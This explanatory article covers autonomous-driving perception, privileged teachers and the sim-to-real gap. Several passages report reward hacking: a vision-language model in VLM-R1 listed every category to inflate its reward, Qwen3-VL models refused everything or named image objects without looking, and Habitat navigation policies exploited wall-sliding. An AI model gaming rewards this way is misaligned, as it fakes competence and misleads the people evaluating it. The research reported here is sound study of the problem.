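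This use of context lowers the average loss, so training reinforces it. It becomes a dangerous shortcut when the system relies on the background instead of the object, or when the usual frequencies don't apply, such as on a motorway where people have just climbed out of a crashed car. An experimenter can test for the shortcut by putting the same person in front of different backgrounds, much as removing the car ahead shows whether a policy responds to red lights or brake lights.

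If a network is trained to find cars and pedestrians, its training doesn't reward it for detecting objects outside those categories, such as a fallen ladder. For *DriveZero*, Xiaomi trained a vision network called DriveVFM without category labels. It learned to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models with different strengths, such as object boundaries and depth. In two example scenes, DriveVFM separated unusual obstacles from the road surface more clearly than DINOv3, one of the four. Two scenes are weak evidence, but the approach avoids limiting the network to a list of categories.

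### Equal scores and unequal danger

Detection benchmarks measure precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two for one kind of object, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over all kinds. Both scores weight every pedestrian equally, whether behind a fence or stepping off the kerb.

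The box measure, intersection over union (IoU), has the same weakness. For a parked car 4 m long and 2 m wide, seen from above, one detector might place its box half a metre too close to the traffic lane and another half a metre too far away. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.6. The first error makes the planner give the car more room than it needs, but the second could make a planner that leaves 40 cm of clearance hit the car.

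Planner-centred metrics measure a detection error by its effect on the plan. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed running the same planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then comparing the two sets of probabilities using KL divergence. If the planner has a 95% probability of braking for a pedestrian stepping into the road, but only 5% when the detector misses her, the divergence is 2.65. If the detector misses someone walking away from the road and the planner's probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero.

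The result depends on the planner. If the planner ignored cyclists, missing one would produce a difference of zero. The metric also measures how much the plan changed, not how much worse it became.

Xiaomi used a simpler planner-centred test for DriveVFM, which measured driving performance directly, and did not evaluate it on a detection benchmark. It kept the planner and training data fixed, swapped the vision network and compared NAVSIM's PDMS driving scores on a scale from 0 to 100. DriveVFM scored 94.4, slightly above the 93.9 of a DINOv3 network of comparable size.

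### Tuning vision models with rewards

Ordinary training cannot easily maximise average precision. The score depends on counts of correct and surplus boxes, and a tiny change to the network usually changes none of them, so there is no gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning does not need this gradient, only a score for each attempt. Pinto and colleagues used it in 2023 to tune networks for object detection, image captioning and other tasks. In 2025, Visual-RFT, Perception-R1 and VLM-R1 applied it to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, including the coordinates of any boxes.

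*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. In one task, the model drew a box around the object that a sentence described. Its reward was the box's overlap (IoU) with the correct box, plus a point for the right answer format. The training sentences described only position and appearance, but the hardest test required more knowledge, such as recognising which football player was the goalkeeper. The original model scored 56.5% on this test. Training on the same examples with an ordinary loss lowered the score to 54.8%, while training with the reward raised it to about 63%.

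In the other task, the model had to find every object on a list, which also included one to three descriptions taken from other images. Shen and colleagues first used mean average precision (mAP) as the reward. They then tested the model on the COCO image collection, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
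| Ordinary loss | 18.5 | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| mAP as the reward | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| mAP with a penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

The paper's text gives the last precision figure as 57.6%, but its tables consistently have 67.3%.

Using plain mean average precision (mAP) as the training reward made the model worse at detection, even when measured by mAP, because the reward and the test calculated the score over different categories. During training, the scoring software ignored any category that wasn't in the image, so drawing a box for a dog brought no penalty if the image had no dog. The model could gain by reporting every category on the list, and its answers became much longer as training went on. In the test, the software counted all 80 COCO categories over the whole collection, so the extra boxes lowered precision. Shen and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking.

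Their repair multiplies the reward by

min(1, number of real objects / number of reported objects)

If an image contains two objects and the model finds both but also reports six that aren't there, its reward falls from 1 to 0.25. The repaired reward produced the best model in the table.

The repaired reward still fixes how heavily missed objects and false detections are penalized relative to each other. Suppose an image contains a car and, with probability p, a pedestrian, and the model places its boxes perfectly. Reporting both gives a reward of 1 if the pedestrian is there and 0.5 if not. Reporting only the car gives 0.5 if the pedestrian is there and 1 if not. Reporting the pedestrian therefore raises the expected reward only if p is above 50%, the threshold that applies when a missed object and a false detection are penalized equally. Under plain mAP, reporting the pedestrian never lowers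 the reward, so the threshold is zero. A driving system would need a threshold between zero and 50%.

The tuned model was also poor at detecting small objects, which matters for driving because a distant pedestrian looks small. On a test of colour descriptions that contains many small objects, it scored 4.5, compared with 22.9 for the specialised detector OmDet.

### Citing evidence without looking

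Vision-language models can also explain what they see, and designers may want to reward good explanations. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the check on the explanation is weak. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged which answers had earned their reward by a trick, such as refusing everything or inventing details of the image.

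| What the reward checks | Hacked answers, smallest model | Hacked answers, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the answer, with an incentive to refuse | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also words from the correct answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Also visual evidence, by keyword | 27.7% | 14.1% |

The reward in the last row was meant to make the models look more carefully at the image. It checked for the names of things in the image, so a model could earn it by naming them without using the image to reach its answer. Hacking increased by two to three percentage points at all four model sizes.

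Training created some of these failures. In several settings, hacked answers were even more common among answers whose reward rose during reinforcement learning than among answers overall.

When a large vision-language model, rather than a keyword list, checked the evidence, the extra reward lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this comparison used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The study also used the same model to judge hacking, which may have made the result look better.

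Yao and colleagues did not test driving systems, and all their models come from one family, but their result is still a reason for caution about driving models that explain their actions. A reward for mentioning the cyclist on the right could teach a model to mention cyclists without making it any better at detecting them.

### What a driving signal preserves

In an end-to-end system, the driving loss can train perception directly. If L is the driving loss, a the planned action, z a feature that perception computes from the image and θ one of the perception network's adjustable numbers, then

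∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

Each factor measures how much one quantity changes when the next one does. If changing the feature doesn't change the planned action, the middle factor is zero, and the driving loss doesn't train the perception system to compute that feature.

A network trained only on driving outcomes can ignore details that don't affect driving, such as the colour of a parked car. But it may also lose objects that rarely affect driving. If children on the pavement never step into the road during training, the best plan is the same with or without a child there, so perception can stop distinguishing the two cases. A detection loss would penalise every missed child, even when the child made no difference to the plan.

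Separate perception labels can improve driving. *LEAD* added images from the CARLA simulator to the real images used to train a planner, using the simulated images' perception labels but none of the simulated driving. The planner's PDMS rose from 85.4 to 86.4, and its score on the harder second version of NAVSIM rose from 28.3 to 31.4.

### Learning from a teacher with exact information

A system that learns from pixels by trial and error has to learn perception and driving at the same time, from the same sparse rewards. A privileged teacher splits the problem by learning to drive first, using exact positions and speeds from the simulator. The teacher policy then provides the right answers for a student that receives only sensor data.

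*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a system in which a student learns to drive from images by copying a teacher, a small policy trained by self-play for 25 billion steps. The student drives every car in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. From each situation the student reaches, the teacher drives on in a copy of the simulator, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's path from the image. In a comparison using a simpler network, this method, a form of DAgger, reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from pixels.

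At this point, the student has learned to drive only in a world of boxes. To prepare it for camera images, the team pairs each real image with a Gigapixel drawing of the same scene. The team then freezes the planning part of the network and trains the perception part on the real image until the network produces the same features and plan as it did for the drawing.

The team tested the result in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes photorealistically, and also tested versions of the method with parts removed.

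| How the student adapts to real images | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|
| Match the features and the plan, with planning frozen | 33.2 |
| Match only the plan, with planning frozen | 18.5 |
| Match only the plan, with planning free to change | 15.8 |

Matching only the plan, which is close to training perception on driving outcomes alone, lowered the score by almost half. The features contained information that the model did not learn well from comparing plans.

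A stronger version of the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained to imitate human drivers. In the most extreme scenes, it scored lower than the imitation network, 21.6 to 32.5. The team found that the imitation network drove fast enough to escape some aggressive cars, while the student yielded and got stuck. Over the whole test, the student collided at an average of 1.95 m/s and the imitation network at 5.27 m/s.

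The drawings also limit what the student learns to detect. They contain no debris, unusual obstacles or weather. If a mattress lies in the lane in the real image, the matching drawing shows an empty lane, so training pushes the student to produce the features of an empty lane. *TerraTransfer++* also aligns a camera-based student with a self-play teacher, using losses on both its internal structure and its actions.

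### DriveZero's camera planner

Xiaomi's DriveZero uses real recordings instead of drawings. Each of about 100,000 recorded moments has camera images and a list of the positions of everything nearby. DriveRL, the teacher trained in simulated traffic, receives the list and drives on for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The student, which never drives during training, learns to predict the teacher's path from the images of four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command.

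The student proposes 64 paths, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres instead of all moving towards an average. A second part of the network predicts how each proposal would do on six components of NAVSIM's score, and the system picks the proposal with the highest predicted total.

A teacher can also provide examples that a recording lacks. If the human driver went straight on, the recording doesn't show how to turn left at the same junction. Xiaomi changes the goal, has DriveRL drive to it, and adds the new path to the training data.

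| What the student learned from | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human paths | 93.9 |
| DriveRL's paths to the original goals | 93.6 |
| DriveRL's paths to the original and changed goals | 94.4 |

The advantage of DriveRL's paths came from the extra goals, for which no human paths existed. For the same goals, they were no better than human paths.

With a larger vision network, the DriveZero planner scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, but it made up for more collisions by driving further. The humans scored 100 for avoiding collisions and 87.5 for progress, while DriveZero scored 99.0 and 93.1. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised its total to 95.3, but its collision score was still only 99.2. The part of the network that picks the path had also trained on the benchmark's scoring formula, so beating the human total is weak evidence of better driving.

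HUGSIM is a more independent test because Xiaomi did no training on it. DriveZero scored 39.4 there, slightly above the 38.5 scored by the student trained in Gigapixel. With the additional simulated scenes, DriveZero scored 46.6. Xiaomi's road demonstration used DriveRL with separate detection and mapping software, so it is not evidence about the camera planner.

### When the teacher sees too much

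Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van. A teacher that receives exact positions brakes from 30 to 10 km/h. The student's image shows only the van, so braking for a van appears to be the correct response. The next van hides no child, and the teacher passes it at 30 km/h. If one van in 20 hides a child, a student that minimises its squared error learns to pass every van at the teacher's average speed, 29 km/h.

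A careful human driver would slow down wherever a child might be hidden from view. The teacher never demonstrates this, because its input always shows whether a child is there. A student can therefore copy the teacher as closely as its cameras allow and still not learn to slow down in these places.

*LEAD* examines this problem in CARLA, where many systems learn from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with exact information. It changes the expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view and to drive more cautiously in conditions the student can see. The modified expert slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even if their exact speeds indicate no collision, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

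The team then trained the same student model separately on each expert's data, using the same amount from each. Both experts scored 73 on the Longest6 v2 routes, so any difference between the students comes from how well each expert's data trained them. The team later changed how the student receives its route.

| Change, added to those above it | Student's driving score |
|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 |
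| Expert limited to what the student can observe | 34.1 |
| Route point combined with the image features earlier | 40.7 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 |

Changing the expert produced the largest gain, well outside the variation between training runs, but the last gain was not clearly outside it. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 m long, the new expert raised the score by only 1.4 points.

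Giving the student better sensors also narrows the gap between it and the expert. With more data and only cameras, the *LEAD* student scored 43. Adding lidar or radar raised its score to 52, and a larger network with both sensors and a different camera arrangement scored 62. But in a town it had never trained in, the student scored 4 on a related measure, while the original expert scored 58.5.

The team tested only a rule-based expert in simulation, and each change required knowledge of driving. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for a learned teacher, although learned teachers have the same problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* lists it as a limitation, because the student can't recover what is hidden behind another vehicle.

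There is a similar mismatch between DriveZero and its teacher, DriveRL. DriveRL receives the last 0.8 seconds of every road user's movement, while DriveZero gets images from a single moment, which don't show how fast another car is going. DriveRL also reacts to traffic during its four-second path. If the car ahead brakes after two seconds, DriveRL slows down, but DriveZero has to predict that path before the brake lights come on. Paths recorded from human drivers pose the same prediction problem. On NAVSIM's time-to-collision measure, DriveRL scored 99.1 and DriveZero 96.0. Missing information about speed could explain part of that difference, but so could ordinary perception errors, and Xiaomi did not test them separately.

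## Why do skills learned in simulation fail on the road?

A driving policy learns from simulated tyres, cameras and other drivers, all of which are slightly inaccurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), explains that some of these errors make no difference to the driving but others mislead engineers. If the simulator is easier than real driving, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives engineers false confidence. A simulator can also give false alarms, and engineers then spend time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

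### Where the gap comes from

The same command can move a simulated car and a real one differently. *Sim2Real-AD*, a 2026 paper on moving a policy from CARLA to a real vehicle, attributes this to differences in wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delay, tyre grip and low-level control. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same steering commands to a small car on an indoor track and to a simulated copy of it. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car's radius was 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. A policy trained in that simulator would steer too little on left-hand bends, and the real car would run wide and leave its lane.

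Delay can cause a crash too. Suppose the simulated brakes respond instantly, and the policy learns to brake from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² and stop 2 m behind the car in front. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 2.8 m before it starts to slow. Unless it brakes harder, it hits the car in front at about 9 km/h. Computing time adds to the delay. KE:SAI points out that a policy can score well on NAVSIM while taking too long to produce a plan for a real car. The AlpaSim challenge therefore sets a target of one plan every 0.1 seconds and limits each policy to 16 GiB of graphics memory.

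Simulated sensor data can be too clean. One system on the small car used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. On a track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the system completed all eight simulated runs, but the real car failed four of eight, hitting an obstacle twice and leaving the track twice. When the team gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions, the real car completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from detecting obstacles with a real sensor, not from planning or steering.

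Many simulators also give the policy information about people whom no sensor on the car could detect, as they do for privileged teachers. If that information shows nobody behind a parked bus, the policy can safely pass it at 50 km/h. On a real street, the car's sensors may detect nobody because the bus is hiding a pedestrian. Suppose she steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car hits her at about 32 km/h. From 30 km/h, it would have stopped in about 9 m.

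Simulated drivers may react faster than people. Suppose the policy merges 10 m ahead of a car travelling 5 m/s faster. A simulated driver who immediately brakes at 4 m/s² matches the policy's speed after closing about 3 m, so the policy learns that such gaps are safe. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react closes 7.5 m before braking and another 3.1 m while braking, and hits the merging car. Rahmani and colleagues note that rule-based driver models capture overall traffic patterns, so a simulator can have realistic traffic jams even without slow-reacting drivers.

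Even if every simulated scene is realistic, the mix of scenes may differ from that on real roads. Suppose 1% of simulated drivers who signal a turn go straight on instead, and would hit a car that had pulled out. With the rewards from the earlier junction example, pulling out is worthwhile below a crash risk of 2.9%, so the policy learns to pull out when a driver signals a turn. If 5% of signalling drivers at a real junction go straight on, pulling out causes a crash one time in 20, and waiting would have the higher expected reward even under the rewards used in training.

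Researchers have studied some of these causes more than others. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 84 studies that addressed only perception, 51 the road scene, 21 the vehicle's movement and 15 the behaviour of other road users. These counts don't show which cause leads to the most crashes.

### How training enlarges the gap

Suppose a simulator gives the tyres 20% too much grip. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a real car that can corner at 7 m/s² can stay on the road at up to 67 km/h. The simulated car can corner at 8.4 m/s² and stay on at up to 74 km/h. A policy that takes the bend at 55 km/h drives the same way in both settings, so testing it would show no difference between them. But if the reward increases with progress, training raises the speed for as long as the simulated car stays on the road. A policy that takes the bend at 72 km/h gets a higher reward in simulation,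 but slides off the real road.

The same can happen with any error that raises the return. Write the simulated return of a policy π as its real return plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Let π_s be the policy with the highest simulated return and π_r the one with the highest real return. J_sim(π_s) is at least as high as J_sim(π_r), so

e(π_s) − e(π_r) ≥ J_real(π_r) − J_real(π_s) ≥ 0

The policy that performs best in simulation gains at least as much from the simulator's errors as the policy that performs best on the road. Its extra gain is at least as large as the amount by which its real return falls short of the other policy's. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, but it searches for high simulated returns, and exploiting errors that raise the return is one way to get them.

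A policy can exploit errors in the simulated physics or traffic even when the reward is correct. A mismatch between the training and test environments can also cause failures without any exploitation. The Tartu policies, for example, broke CARLA's red-light rule because their own simulator defined a violation differently.

### Sliding along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how an exploited simulator error affected indoor robots. They used a version of PPO to train nine navigation policies in the Habitat simulator, for 500 million steps each. The policies had different sensors and training settings, but all had to bring a robot to a given point. The team then scanned a real room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles and ran every policy on the same routes in the room and in its virtual copy. There were 810 runs in total, and the half in the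 real room took 40.5 hours.

In the Habitat simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Some policies learned to push into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, as if the robot had passed through the wall, so the route looked shorter than it was. The real robot couldn't slide this way because its bump sensors stopped it on contact. *Out of the Box*, a 2021 follow-up by another team, found that robots with this habit tend to get stuck in real buildings.

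With sliding switched on, nearly all the policies succeeded on almost every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Kadian and colleagues then changed the test simulator's settings without retraining the policies. The correlation was highest, at 0.844, when they switched sliding off and added no random error to the robot's movements.

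They also used a score that combines success with route efficiency. On this score, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 of 36 to 5. Two policies that estimated depth from camera images show how a ranking could change.

| Policy | Simulated score, sliding on | Simulated score, sliding off | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
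| Trained without sliding | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

With sliding on, the policy that did worse in the real room scored higher in the simulator. Turning sliding off corrected the ranking, but both simulated scores were then too low.

The team chose the settings using the same nine policies and room that produced the correlation of 0.844, so the correlation might be lower elsewhere. Real robots make random movement errors, and the team suspects that leaving these errors out of the simulation worked best because its model of them was wrong.

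Training with sliding did not clearly make the policies worse in reality. The three policies trained with it had an average real score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the other six. Those three were also trained without movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The low correlation means that the original simulator was a poor way to compare policies, but it doesn't mean that every policy trained in it was poor.

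### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the gap for a car by running the same policy through matched scenes in simulation and in the real world. They can then report how far the score drops and whether several policies rank in the same order in both. In the invented example below, the second column shows three planners' scores in one simulator, and the last two columns show two possible sets of real results.

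| Planner | Simulated score | Real score, order holds | Real score, order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| B | 90 | 68 | 88 |
| C | 80 | 55 | 78 |

In the third column, the scores drop by an average of 22 points, but the planners rank in the same order and the correlation with the simulated scores is almost exactly 1. The simulator poorly predicts how well any of the planners will drive, but a team that uses it to choose one will pick the best. In the last column, the average drop is less than 5 points and the correlation is still 0.81, but the team would pick A even though B is better.

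The results reversed on the small indoor car. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both the lidar system and an end-to-end network that steers from camera images.

| System and track | Simulated runs failed | Real runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, same track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

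On the track with the bend, the lidar system beat the end-to-end network in simulation but lost to it in reality. The network had learned from real images, so in this case the simulated images were the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the usual problem. In the unfamiliar room, the same network did worse in reality than simulation had suggested. These results come from a few runs with a toy-sized car, so they show that reversals happen but not how often they would happen with full-size cars. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, a 2026 survey, calls such a reversal a "performance flip" and recommends reporting it alongside lap times.

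Average scores can also hide differences between simulated and real results in individual scenes. If a car is tested on the same 1,000 scenes in simulation and in reality, and crashes in 10 each time, the crash rates match even if it crashed in 10 different scenes. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend in the 2026 review that researchers report how often a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and the reverse.

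Real and simulated results can also differ because the two tests were run differently. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, a 2026 paper, compares real and simulated versions of a stunt in which the car starts in reverse and rotates. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. On the same curve, the faster car would rotate about 2.3 times as quickly even in a perfect simulator. The shape of the path matched without correction, but the rotation rates could be compared only after correcting for speed.

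### Reconstructed scenes and real drives

Simulators like AlpaSim rebuild their scenes from recorded drives, so researchers can pair a real drive with its simulated version. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, using the same policy for the real and simulated drives. Their paper doesn't name the simulator, but NVIDIA, where most of the team worked, says it was AlpaSim. Simulated and real results had a correlation above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

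Luo and colleagues use this correlation to estimate the policy's average real performance from fewer real drives. With n paired episodes and k additional simulated ones, their estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where F is a real result, G is the simulated result for the same episode, G′ is a result from the additional simulations, and β sets how much weight the simulations get. The paired episodes correct for a simulator that is always too optimistic or pessimistic by the same amount. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

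(1/n) · (1 − kρ²/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation and Var(F) is the variance of the real results. If ρ is zero, the simulations don't help. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 781 additional simulations reduced the variance by 82.9%. The 138 real episodes then gave as precise an average as 807 would have given on their own. When the team tried the same method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations saved almost nothing.

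This is the strongest driving comparison here because it uses paired real drives, but it covers only one policy. It therefore can't show whether AlpaSim ranks policies correctly, or whether the match would hold for a policy trained in AlpaSim, which could learn to exploit simulator errors that the tested policy never encountered. The scenes may also explain some of the correlation, since a crowded intersection puts other cars nearby in both the real and simulated versions, almost regardless of how the policy drives. Luo and colleagues add that their method estimates averages, so rare dangers need separate tests.

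Other teams have compared a planner's output on real images with its output on simulated images of the same scenes. *RealEngine*, a 2025 paper presenting a simulator of that name, defines the gap as

gap = |PDMS_real − PDMS_sim| / max(PDMS_real, PDMS_sim)

and reports a gap of about 1%. *DecoupleGS*, a 2026 paper presenting another simulator, tested UniAD with images from four simulators, including HUGSIM, the source of several scores in the previous section.

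| Source of the images | Average path error | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real cameras | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

UniAD's path error was 51% higher with RealEngine's images than with real images. Both results could be right, because the two papers used different planners and measures. For example, a path can shift within its lane without changing PDMS much. But each simulator did well in a test run by its own developers, and errors couldn't build up in either comparison as they would in closed-loop driving.

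*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, a 2025 paper, measures errors that build up over a drive. The team replayed 50 clips of a car following another vehicle or reacting to one cutting in, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real path. The drift was similar whether the car's perception software processed simulated images or the team supplied perception results from the real drive. This suggests the images added little error in those clips, but the comparison didn't cover unusual objects or bad weather.

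### Transfer between simulators and transfer to a vehicle

*Lao Siji*, a 2026 paper, adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot using rollouts from the simulator AlpaSim, then tests the result in AlpaSim and two other simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Good results in the other two would be evidence that the policy hadn't merely adapted to AlpaSim, but not that it would work in a real vehicle, because all three simulators render reconstructed scenes and may share the same errors. In the AlpaSim tests, the other cars also replay their recorded movements instead of reacting.

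The same limit applies to Gigaflow's results in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. If two simulators both leave out brake delay, a policy that learned to stop with 2 m to spare will stop in time in both but could still hit a car on the road.

Evidence from real vehicles is much scarcer. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 91 reported no physical equipment, 76 used a full-size vehicle and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. The review covers peer-reviewed research on testing, so it leaves out unpublished company tests and much of the work on training. *Cam2Sim*, a 2026 paper, compares a real drive with two simulated versions, but on only one public road.

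Even the larger comparisons cover short distances on the road. If the episodes in *Sim2Val* lasted 20 seconds, like AlpaSim's public scenes, the 213 paired drives took 71 minutes and, at an average of 40 km/h, covered about 47 km. The 50 clips in the Gaussian splatting study totaled less than 10 km, averaging 110 m for following and 180 m for cutting in. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so drives this short can reveal steering or perception errors but provide almost no evidence about crash rates.

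## What makes training in simulation carry over to real vehicles?

Engineers can narrow the sim-to-real gap by changing the simulator, the policy's inputs or the training data. Each method corrects only some of the differences between simulation and the road.

| Method | Cause it addresses | What it needs from the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Uncertain physics, delays and appearance | A plausible range for each setting |
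| Fitting the simulator | Measurable differences in how the vehicle responds | Test drives in the vehicle |
| Learned corrections | Errors that the simulator's equations can't represent | Recordings of the vehicle in use |
| Scene reconstruction | Unrealistic images and road layouts | Camera recordings of each scene |
| Learned world models | Unrealistic images and traffic | A large collection of recorded drives |
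| Fine-tuning on real data | Any difference that appears in the data | Real demonstrations or real trial and error |

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the overwhelming majority of studies using deep reinforcement learning were conducted only in simulation, without tests on real vehicles.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one training drive to the next. Let ξ (xi) stand for settings such as tyre grip, brake delay and lighting, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then looks for the network weights θ with the highest average return:

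max over θ of E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(πθ, ξ) ]

A policy's average return, J(πθ, ξ), depends on the simulator's settings ξ, such as grip. If training varies the grip, a policy that takes a bend too fast because one simulator has too much grip will slide off in drives with less, so training no longer rewards the error. Sisask and colleagues, for example, found that their policies could drive in CARLA only after training with varied steering and acceleration response.

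The range matters a great deal. Suppose a car approaches a blind bend, and in every training drive a stopped car comes into view 30 m ahead. The policy brakes fully as soon as the stopped car appears, but it can't measure the strength of the brakes before using them. It earns 0.01 points for each km/h of approach speed and loses 2 points for a crash. The real car's brakes slow it at 7 m/s², which is enough to stop within 30 m from 74 km/h.

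If the simulator draws braking strengths of 6, 7 or 8 m/s² with equal probability, the best speed is 68 km/h, at which even the weakest brakes can stop the car in time. If it draws whole-number strengths from 2 to 8 m/s², the best speed falls to 39 km/h, for a return of 0.39. Raising the speed to 48 km/h would cause a crash in the one drive in seven with the weakest brakes and lower the return to about 0.20. On the real road, the policy trained on the wider range would drive at little more than half the speed the car's brakes allow.

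A policy can also score well on average and still fail in a rare, dangerous setting. If the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s² in 1% of drives and at 6 to 8 m/s² in the rest, crashes from driving at 68 km/h lower the expected reward by just 0.02 points. The policy then keeps its speed and crashes whenever the brakes are weak.

A policy that can estimate the current vehicle dynamics doesn't need to assume the worst case for every car. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) takes this approach in a simulated car-following task, where mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre friction all vary. The estimate has to come from driving the car has already done, so it helps less if the car first brakes hard in an emergency.

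Tests on physical vehicles provide some evidence that random variation helps. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) summarises an experiment by Jang and colleagues on a scaled-down test track with a roundabout. Adding noise to the policy's observations and actions during training cut travel time by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise. Chalaki and colleagues later got better results by training against deliberately chosen disturbances instead of random ones.

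### Fitting the simulator and correcting its errors

An engineer who can measure the real brakes doesn't need such a wide range. Fitting a simulator means choosing the settings that best reproduce the recorded motion of the vehicle:

ξ̂ = argmin over ξ of Σₜ ‖xₜ(real) − xₜ(sim, ξ)‖²

Here xₜ is the vehicle's measured position and speed at step t. If the car needs 13.8 m to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes engage, it is decelerating at about 7 m/s². The engineer can then randomise the deceleration between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s² in simulation, and the policy learns to approach the bend at 71 km/h. But the fit reflects only the conditions on the day of the test. On a wet road where the brakes provide only 4 m/s², a car at that speed needs 49 m to stop.

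Fitting also can't repair an equation that leaves something out. A learned correction adds a second model, g, to the simulator's own prediction, f:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + g(xₜ, aₜ)

Training fits g to the difference between what the simulator predicted and what the vehicle did.

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known success, a racing drone called Swift. The team trained a policy in simulation with PPO, then flew the drone with it on a real track while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. The recordings revealed errors in the simulated aerodynamics and in the drone's estimates of its own position. The team fitted a separate model to each kind of error, added both models to the simulator and continued training there.

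Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. In April 2025, a TU Delft drone with a single camera also beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

This method suits racing because the drone repeats the same track, so a few real flights cover most of the situations it will meet. A car on public roads would need corrections for far more surfaces, loads and speeds. Swift also flew without observing its opponents, so its training didn't need a realistic model of how they would respond.

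### Rebuilding recorded scenes

3D Gaussian splatting makes simulated camera images more realistic. It represents a recorded scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacity until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recordings. The program can then render the scene from nearby positions where the camera never was.

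In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such scenes to train an end-to-end policy by trial and error. They first trained its perception on labels and its planning on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then picked 4,305 risky moments in dense traffic, reconstructed each one, and used 3,968 for training with PPO and 337 for testing. The reward consisted only of penalties for hitting moving or fixed objects and for straying too far from the human driver's path or heading.

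Any of these events also ended the drive, because the rendered images become unreliable once the car leaves the recorded path. Training therefore covers small mistakes and recoveries, but not long detours.

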